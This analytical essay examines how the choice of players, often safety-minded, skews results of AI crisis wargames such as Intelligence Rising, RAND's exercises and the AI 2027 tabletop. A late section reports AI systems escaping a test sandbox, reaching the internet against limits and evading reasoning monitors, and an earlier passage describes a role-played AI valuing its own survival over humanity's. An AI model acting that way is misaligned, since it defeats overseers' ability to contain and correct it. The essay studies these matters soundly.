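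The facilitators also saw players become more confident in their portrayals over the years. But a confident portrayal may be inaccurate, since a player can play a Chinese vice-premier fluently on the basis of a few news stories. The facilitators did not test the portrayals against real officials. These observations are the impressions of three people who helped design the game and filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

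Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival reasons as one does. For example, an American playing the Chinese government might back down over Taiwan because the economic cost looks too high to her, without asking whether Chinese leaders would weigh that cost the same way. If Americans play both sides, the crisis may unfold plausibly while both governments behave like American ones.

Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, argues that Americans are especially prone to projecting their own point of view onto others, whereas East Asians adopt other viewpoints more flexibly. She draws on cross-cultural psychology, where she acknowledges that findings are mixed, and an average difference between populations is a poor guide to any one player. An organiser will probably find more use in her practical point that most American players have little direct experience of China to correct their assumptions,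 because few Americans speak a Chinese language and travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used "mirror image" differently in 1961. After visiting the Soviet Union, he noticed that Soviet citizens and Americans had much the same distorted picture of each other, with each side seeing the other as the aggressor. Abbe finds the same pattern between the United States and China today. A player with this distorted picture will portray the rival as too hostile, whereas a player who assumes that everyone reasons as she does will portray the rival as too much like herself.

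Telling players that foreigners think differently could also lead them to play a caricature. Kertzer and colleagues found that foreign policy elites wrongly saw the American public as isolationist. They traced the error mainly to stereotypes, and much less to elites projecting their own views.

Asking players to see the rival's perspective may not help either. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports paired survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States. A security dilemma arises when each country arms itself for defence and the other mistakes this for preparation to attack. Respondents in both countries showed signs of this thinking, especially in China. Prompting them to consider the other country's perspective often made them favour escalation over cooperation.

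The effect of taking a rival's perspective depended on what people already believed about the rival. After considering a US naval patrol from Beijing's side, an American who thinks that China is frightened may decide to call it off, while one who thinks that China wants to drive the United States out of Asia may decide to send more ships. Telling players in a game to think like the rival could therefore widen the differences between them, although these experiments asked ordinary people for their policy preferences and did not have them play the rival.

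A few lines of reassuring context in a briefing pack are unlikely to ease players' own threat perceptions much. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* tested whether Chinese and American threat perceptions would ease if people considered trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that the other side feels threatened too, and found that none of these eased them readily.

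### Imitating a leader or holding the office

An organiser can ask players to do what a particular leader would do, or to hold that leader's office and use their own judgement. RAND asks for something close to the second. In the cyberattack exercise, Smith and colleagues told players to engage in "light roleplay". Players represented the interests and responsibilities of their post, but did not have to stick to these or copy anyone who had held it. Some other groups in the same series do not play officials, and draw on their own skills and experience.

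A player who tries to imitate Xi Jinping is predicting what he would do, so her choices are poor evidence of what she would do with his powers. She can predict him correctly even if she disagrees with everything he does, but only if she knows a lot about him. A scholar who has spent years reading his speeches in Chinese may therefore be a better choice for the role than a former US cabinet secretary.

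When a player uses her own judgement in an assigned role, her choices are evidence of what someone like her would do in that position. They help predict what real leaders would do only if she resembles them in the ways that affect the decision, so all the doubts about student and expert players apply here too.

RAND mainly wanted to learn what officials would need in a crisis, and its instruction suits that purpose well. Players pointed out that the government would need secure backup communications and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Only one player has to notice that a plan is missing, and the gap exists regardless of who notices it. RAND deliberately sought players with varied experience for this reason, which suggests it expected people in the same role to notice different things.

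The instruction to roleplay lightly is less suitable for predicting policy. If the player acting as Secretary of Defense argues against retaliation, she might be speaking for the Pentagon, imitating the current secretary or giving her own opinion, since the instruction allows all three. Four runs are also far too few to estimate how often a real committee would make the same recommendation.

In *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* (1974), Thorson cites Charles Hermann's point that a simulation can be fairly valid for one purpose and very unsatisfactory for another. Thorson defines a simulation by the system it represents, the representation and the operating rules, so changing any of these creates a new simulation. An instruction about how to play a role can reasonably count as one of the rules. If RAND reran the cyberattack scenario and told players to do what the current officials would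 do, it would be running a different simulation and should not combine the recommendations with those from the first four runs.

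## Who has played games about advanced AI

The documented games about advanced AI, including RAND's, have mostly drawn on people who already follow the subject. Many are safety-minded players, who already see advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe, often because they work or train in AI safety or governance. It is hard to say how many, because organisers usually record players' occupations but not their beliefs.

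### Intelligence Rising

Players of Intelligence Rising form four teams, usually of two or three people each, that represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as regulating a company or spying on a rival, and decides which AI research to pursue. Every team commits before it learns what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together.

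Gruetzemacher and colleagues break down the 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024 by the kind of group that played:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Effective altruism conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Courses and student groups account for 19 of the 43 games. No government body has a row of its own, though officials may have played as members of a think tank, a course or one of the groups under "other". The four company games seem closest to the ideal of having real decision-makers play, but three of them took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to the list of games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide. The list also doesn't show how senior the players were.

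Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work directly on risks from AI. Its conferences hosted only 12 percent of the games, but those games had 20 to 60 players each, or 100 to 300 in all. The other 38 games usually had 8 to 12 players each, or roughly 300 to 460 in all. So the conferences probably supplied between a fifth and a half of all players.

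The 12 percent figure, which counts games, is the relevant one for claims about how often the companies raced, because each game produces one outcome. For claims about what players believed or learned, the relevant figure is the larger share, which counts people. A large fraction of those people came from a single movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

Most players in at least 25 of the 43 games had chosen a career in AI or were preparing for one. In at least 10 games, more than half worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Another 14 games had at least a couple of players who were doing one or the other, and the remaining four may have had none.

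People who work in AI development aren't necessarily safety-minded. An engineer who improves ad targeting, for example, may never have thought about catastrophe. Still, groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this kept the players clustered around people interested in AI strategy and risks. They also describe their players as younger, more educated and more affluent than average. The only client with a fixed location outside Europe and North America was a student group in Singapore, which played online in September 2020.

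The facilitators also noticed that later players arrived knowing more about AI risk, so a student group from 2020 might have played quite differently from a 2024 group that looks identical in the table. The count leaves out games that used a revised version introduced in 2023.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. RAND's Day After AGI exercises put players in the seats of the President's most senior advisers during a crisis on the way there. The cyberattack exercise discussed earlier, called Robot Insurgency, belongs to this series. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues report who took part in each run. The totals here are sums of their figures:

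| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

A third of the players were current or former officials, a much larger share than in most games, but no single run came close to that share. Officials filled only 6 of the 39 seats in the first three runs and all 11 in the fourth. In the third run, nine of the twelve people advising the President were junior analysts.

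Comparing the third run with the fourth would provide little evidence about whether officials play differently. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and with one run of each kind, a single persuasive player could account for any difference.

Smith and colleagues count seven principals among the players, but they may be using the term more loosely than usual. They write that in two groups, principals played roles they knew from direct experience, yet the highest former post they name is deputy secretary, one rank below the cabinet. Their description of the groups also suggests that principals took part in every run, but their table shows none in the third.

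RAND first invited officials whose current or most recent office dealt significantly with AI policy. It then added agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people the first invitees recommended, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, and finally people RAND's AI policy experts suggested. RAND chose analysts from its own staff, universities and other think tanks for their familiarity with AI and its implications for national security.

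Within government, RAND invited the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security isn't among them, although protecting power and water systems from cyberattack is a large part of its work. Smith and colleagues list nobody from an AI company among the players.

Recruiting people who are interested in AI is sensible because they will have something to say, but the committee in a real crisis would consist of whoever held the posts that week, including secretaries who had delegated AI to an assistant and not thought about it since. RAND deliberately mixed technical experts with policymakers who had no technical background, but even those policymakers were interested in AI.

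People can be interested in AI without being alarmed about it, and RAND's players differed in their outlook. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another exercise in the series, in which players learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Some players worried more about losing to China and wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Others worried more about the danger to humanity and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

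RAND has since used a larger pool. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. As the earlier runs showed, the mix of players can vary widely between exercises. With an average of 12 players, there could have been six officials in every exercise, or only officials in two exercises and almost none in the other eight.

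### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help build their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027, with outcomes ranging from peaceful to catastrophic. The group's tabletop exercise starts from that forecast and lets players decide what happens next.

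Most of what outsiders know about the players comes from people who attended, such as Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher. His *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes about a dozen people around a conference table, each of whom the organisers had selected for a role. One played the US President, another played the chief of staff, and a single person represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. The players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security, which suggests a capable group, but Adler doesn't say how many had worked in government or how senior they had been.

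Adler writes that he, the organisers and many other AI researchers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. According to Semafor, the organisers followed their first forecast with a 2026 report that calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research.

At least some of these games follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule lets serving officials and company employees speak freely about ideas, such as nationalising an AI company, that they might lose their jobs for discussing publicly. But it also prevents readers from finding out whether a former White House official or a forecaster played the President, whether the player running the leading AI company had ever worked at one, or whether the same enthusiasts play month after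 month.

It also means public accounts come from players who chose to write one. Someone who spent an afternoon playing the Secretary of Defense and found it silly probably won't publish an essay about it. An essay about how the game changed a player's mind is good evidence that this can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does.

Other groups run the exercise with their own players, so readers learn very little about who produced a result from knowing that it came from "the AI 2027 exercise". The listing for a Munich session, *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, welcomed anyone interested in the future of AI who wanted to "hang out with cool nerds". A local community for AI safety, ethics and governance hosted a session in Montréal, also called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version adapted to cover farming and animal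 welfare, and some of them played governments and AI companies.

### Officials, companies and other continents

Several other games in 2025 reached, or tried to reach, beyond these circles. In April, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise in Washington on AI crises and the future of conflict. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), it took place alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium that brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The symposium was a promising place to find officials and company staff, but the people who attended it did not necessarily join the exercise. The most senior may have been especially unlikely to take part, since they are usually the first to leave for other meetings.

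Georgia Tech drew its players from its own researchers and faculty, who represented governments, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations in a half-day simulation of a crisis involving cyberattacks and a possible biological attack. The university's AI Safety Initiative and Model UN club designed the exercise, according to Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*, so the designers were probably more safety-minded than the players. This reduces bias from the choice of players but not from the scenario, since a crisis in which AI makes everything steadily more dangerous can push even a sceptical professor towards caution.

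Examples from outside Europe and North America are scarce. *Rehearsing the Future* describes a group that met in India in the summer of 2025 and built a free single-player exercise run by an AI system. The exercise simulates a crisis over election misinformation, not advanced AI. Its designers complain that such exercises are expensive and open only to elites, nearly the opposite of the problem in most of the games described here.

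China has a seat in most of the games, but none of these organisers reports a serving Chinese official among the players. This is understandable, because an official in Beijing would take a considerable risk by improvising her government's AI strategy in front of foreigners. The Chinese side is therefore nearly always played by people who live outside China.

### How the skew arises

Nobody has to exclude sceptics for a pool to end up with few of them. Suppose that 10 percent of the people who might reasonably play a game about AI are safety-minded. Because their friends talk about such things, they are three times as likely as anyone else to hear about it. Because the subject matters to them, they are also twice as likely to accept. Together these make them six times as likely to play, so their share of the players is:

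(0.10 × 6) ÷ (0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 1) = 40%

The organiser might then fill the next game by asking these players to suggest acquaintances, 40 percent of whom are safety-minded. If the same two preferences apply again, the share rises to 80 percent. The figures are invented and real networks are messier, but they show how two fairly mild preferences can turn a small minority into a large majority within two games. Intelligence Rising found its groups by word of mouth, and RAND asked some of its invitees for recommendations, so both were exposed to this effect to some degree. RAND's formal list of agencies would have limited the effect in its case.

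Funding can also affect who plays. The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, provided the first funding for the research on Intelligence Rising. RAND paid for Robot Insurgency partly with gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all prominent supporters of work on AI safety. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no reason to think that any of them chose the players. They are more likely to affect which games get made. People who fear an AI catastrophe fund games about one, and those games attract players who have thought about it. A donor who saw AI mainly as a matter of trade and jobs might have funded a different game, with economists as the players.

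One of the organisers' aims could work against the skew. Intelligence Rising exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its organisers have reason to recruit people who aren't already worried about them, such as insurers, generalist civil servants and sceptics. The two insurance companies and the Georgia Tech professors may be examples of this. But someone at each insurance company still had to decide that simulating an AI catastrophe was worth an afternoon of their colleagues' time, and that person was probably not a sceptic.

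Organisers in another field have shown that it is possible to recruit participants with a range of opinions. The writer Barton Gellman organised five exercises on how American institutions would cope if an authoritarian candidate became president. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post that presents his project as a model, quotes his description of the 175 participants, who included Republicans, Democrats and independents, as well as veterans of the first Trump administration and of earlier administrations from both parties. Such recruitment is easier when the opposing groups have names and people will say which one they belong to. No register exists of people who think AI risk is exaggerated, but an organiser could ask potential participants for their views.

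### How far outlooks differ

A skewed pool of players could matter because people's views of AI risk differ. Surveys suggest that they differ a lot, though the split is not simply between worried specialists and a relaxed public.

Concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of them would count as safety-minded by a loose definition. Players at an effective altruism conference probably differ from them less in believing that catastrophe is possible than in how much time they have spent on the subject.

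Experts who are more familiar with the arguments do seem to be more concerned. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people, or people who find the subject implausible may never read about it. Either way, a team of randomly chosen AI engineers would probably need the game's briefing to explain ideas that safety researchers already take for granted.

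In the United States, the public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are. The Pew Research Center (2025) reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of adults. The question covered AI's effects in general, from jobs to medicine, so the results don't show how many people fear extinction. But an organiser who replaced safety researchers with members of the public shouldn't expect most of the new players to be optimistic about AI. Some might sign the same treaty as the safety researchers because they want to slow AI down to protect jobs.

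Officials' views are harder to estimate, because these surveys cover researchers and the general public, not the people who would sit on a crisis committee. The split among RAND's players over China and safety shows that people close to national security policy can disagree sharply about AI. But RAND chose its players partly for their interest in the subject, so the split can't show how common each view is among serving officials.

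## Whether safety-minded players change reported cooperation, racing and caution

Players who fear an AI catastrophe could make a game more cautious, less cautious, or hardly different. Someone who has spent years worrying about AI that escapes human control may find it hard to order its release, even as an imaginary chief executive. But if she believes real chief executives are reckless, she may play one that way and race more. Her beliefs may also hardly matter, because the rules reward whoever develops advanced AI first.

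These explanations predict different results if an organiser changes one feature of a game and keeps the rest:

| Why players act as they do | If sceptics replace safety-minded players | If new rules reward waiting |
|---|---|---|
| They follow their own views | More racing | Little change |
| They imitate leaders as they imagine them | A change only if sceptics imagine leaders differently | Little change |
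| They respond to incentives | Little change | Much less racing |

Most players probably do some of each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept the core rules of Intelligence Rising much the same across their 43 games and did not compare player pools, so their results are only weak evidence of which explanation matters most.

### Champions of safety who launched anyway

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the players' personal biases or a cynical attempt to gain "soft power", meaning influence over others, which is one of each team's resources in the game. If personal bias is the reason, a pool of sceptical players would produce fewer champions, but sceptics seeking soft power would have just as much to gain from talking about safety.

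The game may also turn players into champions of safety, even in groups that started without one. In the first couple of turns, players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and they usually moved on to catastrophic risks later. Some teams took up safety only midway through.

No team ever delayed deploying "radically transformative AI" because of imminent safety concerns, though many players knew about the dangers and had spoken up for safety while playing as companies. Radically transformative AI is the most advanced technology in the game and would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the chance to delay.

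This looks like strong evidence against the idea that players bring their own caution into the game, but at least some players were willing to stop earlier, if not at the last step. In some games, they agreed to pause AI development before anyone reached artificial general intelligence, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe. They don't say how many games included such a pause, and they call these cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic".

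The format may explain why. Teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, when a delay is worth much less than in real life because a team that waits ends the game without launching. A real company could use a six-month delay to fix its system and then launch it.

The rules for the ending also put winning in conflict with safety. Each team that deploys rolls dice for whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system generally spoils the ending for everyone. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) when two teams deploy and 80 percent when only one does. A player who cares only about a good ending should therefore wait, even though her team has a better chance of winning if she deploys. Safety-minded players presumably care about good endings more than most people do, so if they deployed anyway, they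 were probably trying to win or portraying someone who would deploy.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The players' responses to that pressure are therefore more informative than the racing itself. Governments that adopted strong safety policies early sometimes lost interest in later turns and moved on to other goals, which suggests that caution can fade under pressure even when some players start out cautious.

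### Careless companies and careful governments

Players portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either the American or Chinese government, especially near the end. Companies put most of their research effort into making AI more capable. They ignored safety until the last moment, or tried to get governments to share the cost.

The contrast between the seats suggests that the role affected the safety researcher's choices, because her own views alone would have made her about as careful playing a company as playing a government. She may have been acting on her picture of technology executives or responding to the incentives she faced. A government in Intelligence Rising can pursue victory through military, diplomatic or cyber power, while a company depends much more on its AI research. Caution therefore sets a company back more, so even a player with a high opinion of executives might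 be less careful when playing a company.

One observation suggests that players' backgrounds matter. People with technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance or markets. Filling a game with AI specialists could therefore increase attention to building AI as well as to its dangers, which complicates the worry about a cautious player pool.

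Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that later players' greater knowledge focused games on the harder problems of racing and coordination, but did not lead to any delayed deployments. However, players can know about a risk without wanting to stop, and the early players were not a random sample of the public.

### What zero delays in 43 games can rule out

An event that never happened in 43 games could still have a small chance of happening in each one. If every game independently has probability *p* of a delay, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁴³. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest delay rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, which is about 7 percent. The same calculation works for subsets of the games:

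| Games counted | Number | Highest plausible delay rate |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 43 | 7% |
| Most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to | 25 | 11% |
| Facilitator filled in a written form | 17 | 16% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 | 45% |

The last row matters most here, because those five games probably had the most safety-minded players. Even if all five included an explicit offer to delay, such players could choose delay almost half the time and still, by luck, produce five games without a delay. So the record shows that delays were rare in Intelligence Rising as a whole, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when nearly every player fears a catastrophe.

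These bounds also assume that the games were independent and that the facilitators remember them correctly. The three facilitators shared lessons along the way, and they describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. To write up their experience, each first listed recurring patterns separately, and then a colleague who had not facilitated the games led them in grouping the lists. This gives some protection against one person's memory dominating, but not against all three overlooking the same thing.

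I trust the facilitators' memory that there were no delays more than their memory of the champions. If a team had built the most powerful technology in history and declined to use it, that would have stood out, and somebody would probably have remembered it. The claim that "almost every game" had a champion holds only if the facilitators used the same standard to distinguish champions from ordinary teams for almost four years.

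Another 400 games could bring the bound on how often similar players delay under similar rules below 1 percent, but that bound still wouldn't apply to real chief executives. The players' decision to launch despite their worries suggests that less worried executives would launch too, but only if the players chose as themselves. If they were imitating executives they considered reckless, the zero rate of delay reflects their opinion of executives.

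### One champion, four signatures

A player pool skewed toward safety-minded people can distort some results much more than others, depending on how many players each one requires. One willing player is enough to give a game a safety champion, but a pause that covers every team needs all of them to agree.

If each of ten players has a 10 percent chance of being inclined to champion safety, the chance that a game includes at least one such player is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is over 99 percent. A share of only about 26 percent is enough to produce a champion in 95 percent of games. So "almost every game had a champion" suggests that more than a few people in the pool were safety-minded, or that the game made them so, but it doesn't show whether the share was a quarter of the pool or all of it.

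Agreements that need every team's consent are much more sensitive to who is playing. If each of four teams independently accepts a pause with probability 0.9, all four accept 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If each accepts with probability 0.6, all four accept 13 percent of the time. A 30-point difference in each team's chance of accepting therefore becomes a 53-point difference in how often the pause is agreed. An organiser whose players are too agreeable could report that a pause is likely when it would usually fail with more typical players.

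Real teams negotiate, so their decisions are not independent. One team's signature may persuade the others to sign, or one team's refusal may give the others an excuse to refuse. If all four teams always made the same choice, they would all accept 90 percent of the time in one pool and 60 percent in the other, so the gap would stay at 30 points. Most games probably fall between this case and full independence.

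The same arithmetic applies to broken agreements. In the few Intelligence Rising games in which teams agreed to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI together, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team defected, typically one with a lot of AI research capacity. But most agreements can break down even when each team is quite trustworthy. If each of four teams independently keeps its word five times in six, at least one will defect in 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52 percent, of games.

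Detecting a pool effect as large as the one in the pause example would take few games. If one pool agreed to a pause in 66 percent of games and another in 13 percent, about a dozen games with each pool would give an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have already run far more games than that. They say that comparing their lessons with games in other parts of the world and with different audiences would be informative, but they did not make that comparison. The comparison of soldiers, technologists and students that Schneider described concerns an automated weapon in the Taiwan Strait, so even a clear result there would not show how different pools behave in a race to build advanced AI.

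### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

The outcome of a game may depend less on how many players are cautious than on which ones are. One player has published an account of two games run by the AI Futures Project. In the first, the scenario's US administration was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. It failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

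The player's explanation is about bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more international influence, and if talks fail, it can go back to a race that it will probably win. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that the future is worth 100 points, and that a race would give 90 to the United States and 10 to China but carries a 20 percent risk of losing everything:

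| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race, counting the risk | 72 | 8 |
| Race, ignoring the risk | 90 | 10 |
| Safe pause, with an agreed split | 80 | 20 |

If both governments take the risk seriously, both prefer the pause. If only China does, the United States refuses because it expects 90 points from the race and only 80 from the pause. China's worry gives it a reason to seek a deal but nothing extra to offer, so it would have to raise the United States' share above 90. That would leave China fewer than 10 points, barely better than the 8 it expects from the race. If pausing itself loses any points, there may be no deal.

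Two games are weak evidence for this argument. If a pause had an even chance of success whichever government proposed it, the same pair of results would occur by luck a quarter of the time. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrived, which left China little time to act. One organiser thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal and wanted to see someone try again.

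The caution in these games also came from the scenario, which required one player to act worried about AI whatever her own views. The other players tried to behave as they expected the real people to. The games therefore show what can happen when a leader is cautious, rather than how a player's own caution affects play. In other games, a safety-minded player might let her own caution affect how she plays her role. That could turn a race into a pause if she plays the President, but it might suit the role if she represents campaigners for AI safety. When organisers report results, listing the roles that safety-minded players held is therefore more useful than counting those players.

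Safety-minded players can also make a game more dangerous if one of them plays the AI. Adler used dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's. His own views were unlikely to make that character cautious. If anything, someone who has thought hard about how an AI might deceive its makers will play a misaligned one more skilfully than a sceptic would. The resulting catastrophe would partly reflect who played the AI, even if all the other players were typical of real leaders.

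### What companies and governments did in 2026

Since the last of the 43 games, in July 2024, real companies have had to decide whether to slow down development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI paused training again in September, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, after an AI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot during training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

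OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Its own researchers had raised concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which no team in Intelligence Rising would do with its own technology, but OpenAI's decision was much easier than the one facilitators offered. The model was an update to an existing product, while the technology in the game was expected to remake society. The delay didn't hand anyone victory, and OpenAI could try again soon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. OpenAI had also just been through several embarrassing incidents, while a team in the game has to give up a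 win because of a danger that may never materialise.

Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both the training pauses and the withheld model as ways of pacing its work. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a company that keeps building while it delays a release isn't pacing, because its capabilities grow just as fast. On that view, the training pauses are better evidence of caution than the withheld model, though the September pause ended within weeks.

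The replacement model was not clearly safer than the one OpenAI was already offering. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. In some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI. The delay may still have fixed the particular faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not stop OpenAI from releasing a more capable model.

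The pauses are closer to those that players of Intelligence Rising sometimes agreed to before reaching artificial general intelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were perhaps too quick to doubt that such pauses are realistic, at least when the pause is short and something has just gone wrong. This doesn't extend to a pause long enough to verify that an advanced system is safe, which no company has tried. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported in late November that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases.

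Anthropic's conduct was similarly mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry must improve AI more slowly, but added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). The company delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to strengthen its security, and said that it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop training new models entirely.

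Many players are probably more like these employees than like the employees' bosses. Such employees can raise concerns inside the company and sometimes get a release delayed. But in the game, two or three players usually represent the whole company. A safety researcher who plays the chief executive has no employees below her to raise concerns, so she may combine an executive's powers with a researcher's worries. Or, if she fully adopts the role of a ruthless executive, nobody in the simulated company may express those worries. Either way, the game would misrepresent how caution enters a company's decisions.

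Governments matched the players' portrayals less closely. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump rejected it, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a summit in November, he said that AI needed careful management but that the United States would oppose anything to "control and stifle" it (*US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

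In public, the companies sounded more cautious than the American government, the reverse of how players had portrayed them. Players may have expected too much caution from governments and too little from executives. But companies in Intelligence Rising also talked to governments about safety while racing in private, so chief executives' calls for a slowdown are consistent with the game. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, which resembles the cynical explanation for safety champions. The pauses in training are harder to dismiss because a company gives up more by pausing than by giving a speech, but they don't show what the company would do if waiting meant losing the race for good.

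Trump's refusal also fits the players' expectation that a shift of power to the right would disrupt American efforts to reduce AI risk. But a few months of one president's conduct can't show whether players generally portray governments accurately, and this evidence covers only one of the game's two governments.

If incentives drive most of the racing, it matters whether a game models them accurately. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them, for example by training on the outputs of American models. When the leader holds back a release, its followers have less to learn from and may slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and still keep its lead more easily than many people think. If this is right, a game in which the rival continues at full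 speed whenever the leader waits would overstate how much of its lead the leader loses by waiting, and would probably produce too much racing even if real chief executives played it.

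## How to correct for who played

A more realistic rival might remove some of the racing from a game about AI, but organisers still wouldn't know how much of the remaining racing came from the players. They can try to measure the players' influence, adjust for it, or make only claims that depend on it less. Whichever they choose, they first have to record who played.

### What to report about players

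A count of experts leaves out what the players were experts in, how they were recruited and which roles they played. Suppose that two games each had nine experts among their twelve players. In one, the nine were AI safety researchers who answered a post on a mailing list. In the other, the organiser sent letters inviting three former arms control negotiators, three data centre managers and three scholars of Chinese politics. If both games ended in a pause, the second result would be much more surprising. Roles matter too, because a scholar of Chinese politics who plays the American President is close to a novice in that role.

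A reader needs at least five facts about the player in each seat:

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Highest post held, and when | Someone who has advised a president differs from someone who has written about it |
| Nationality | A player may know the government she represents only from outside |
| Field | "Expert" can mean almost anything |
| View of AI risk before the game | The player may already have favoured caution |
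| How the organiser found her | Some kinds of people may have had no chance of an invitation |

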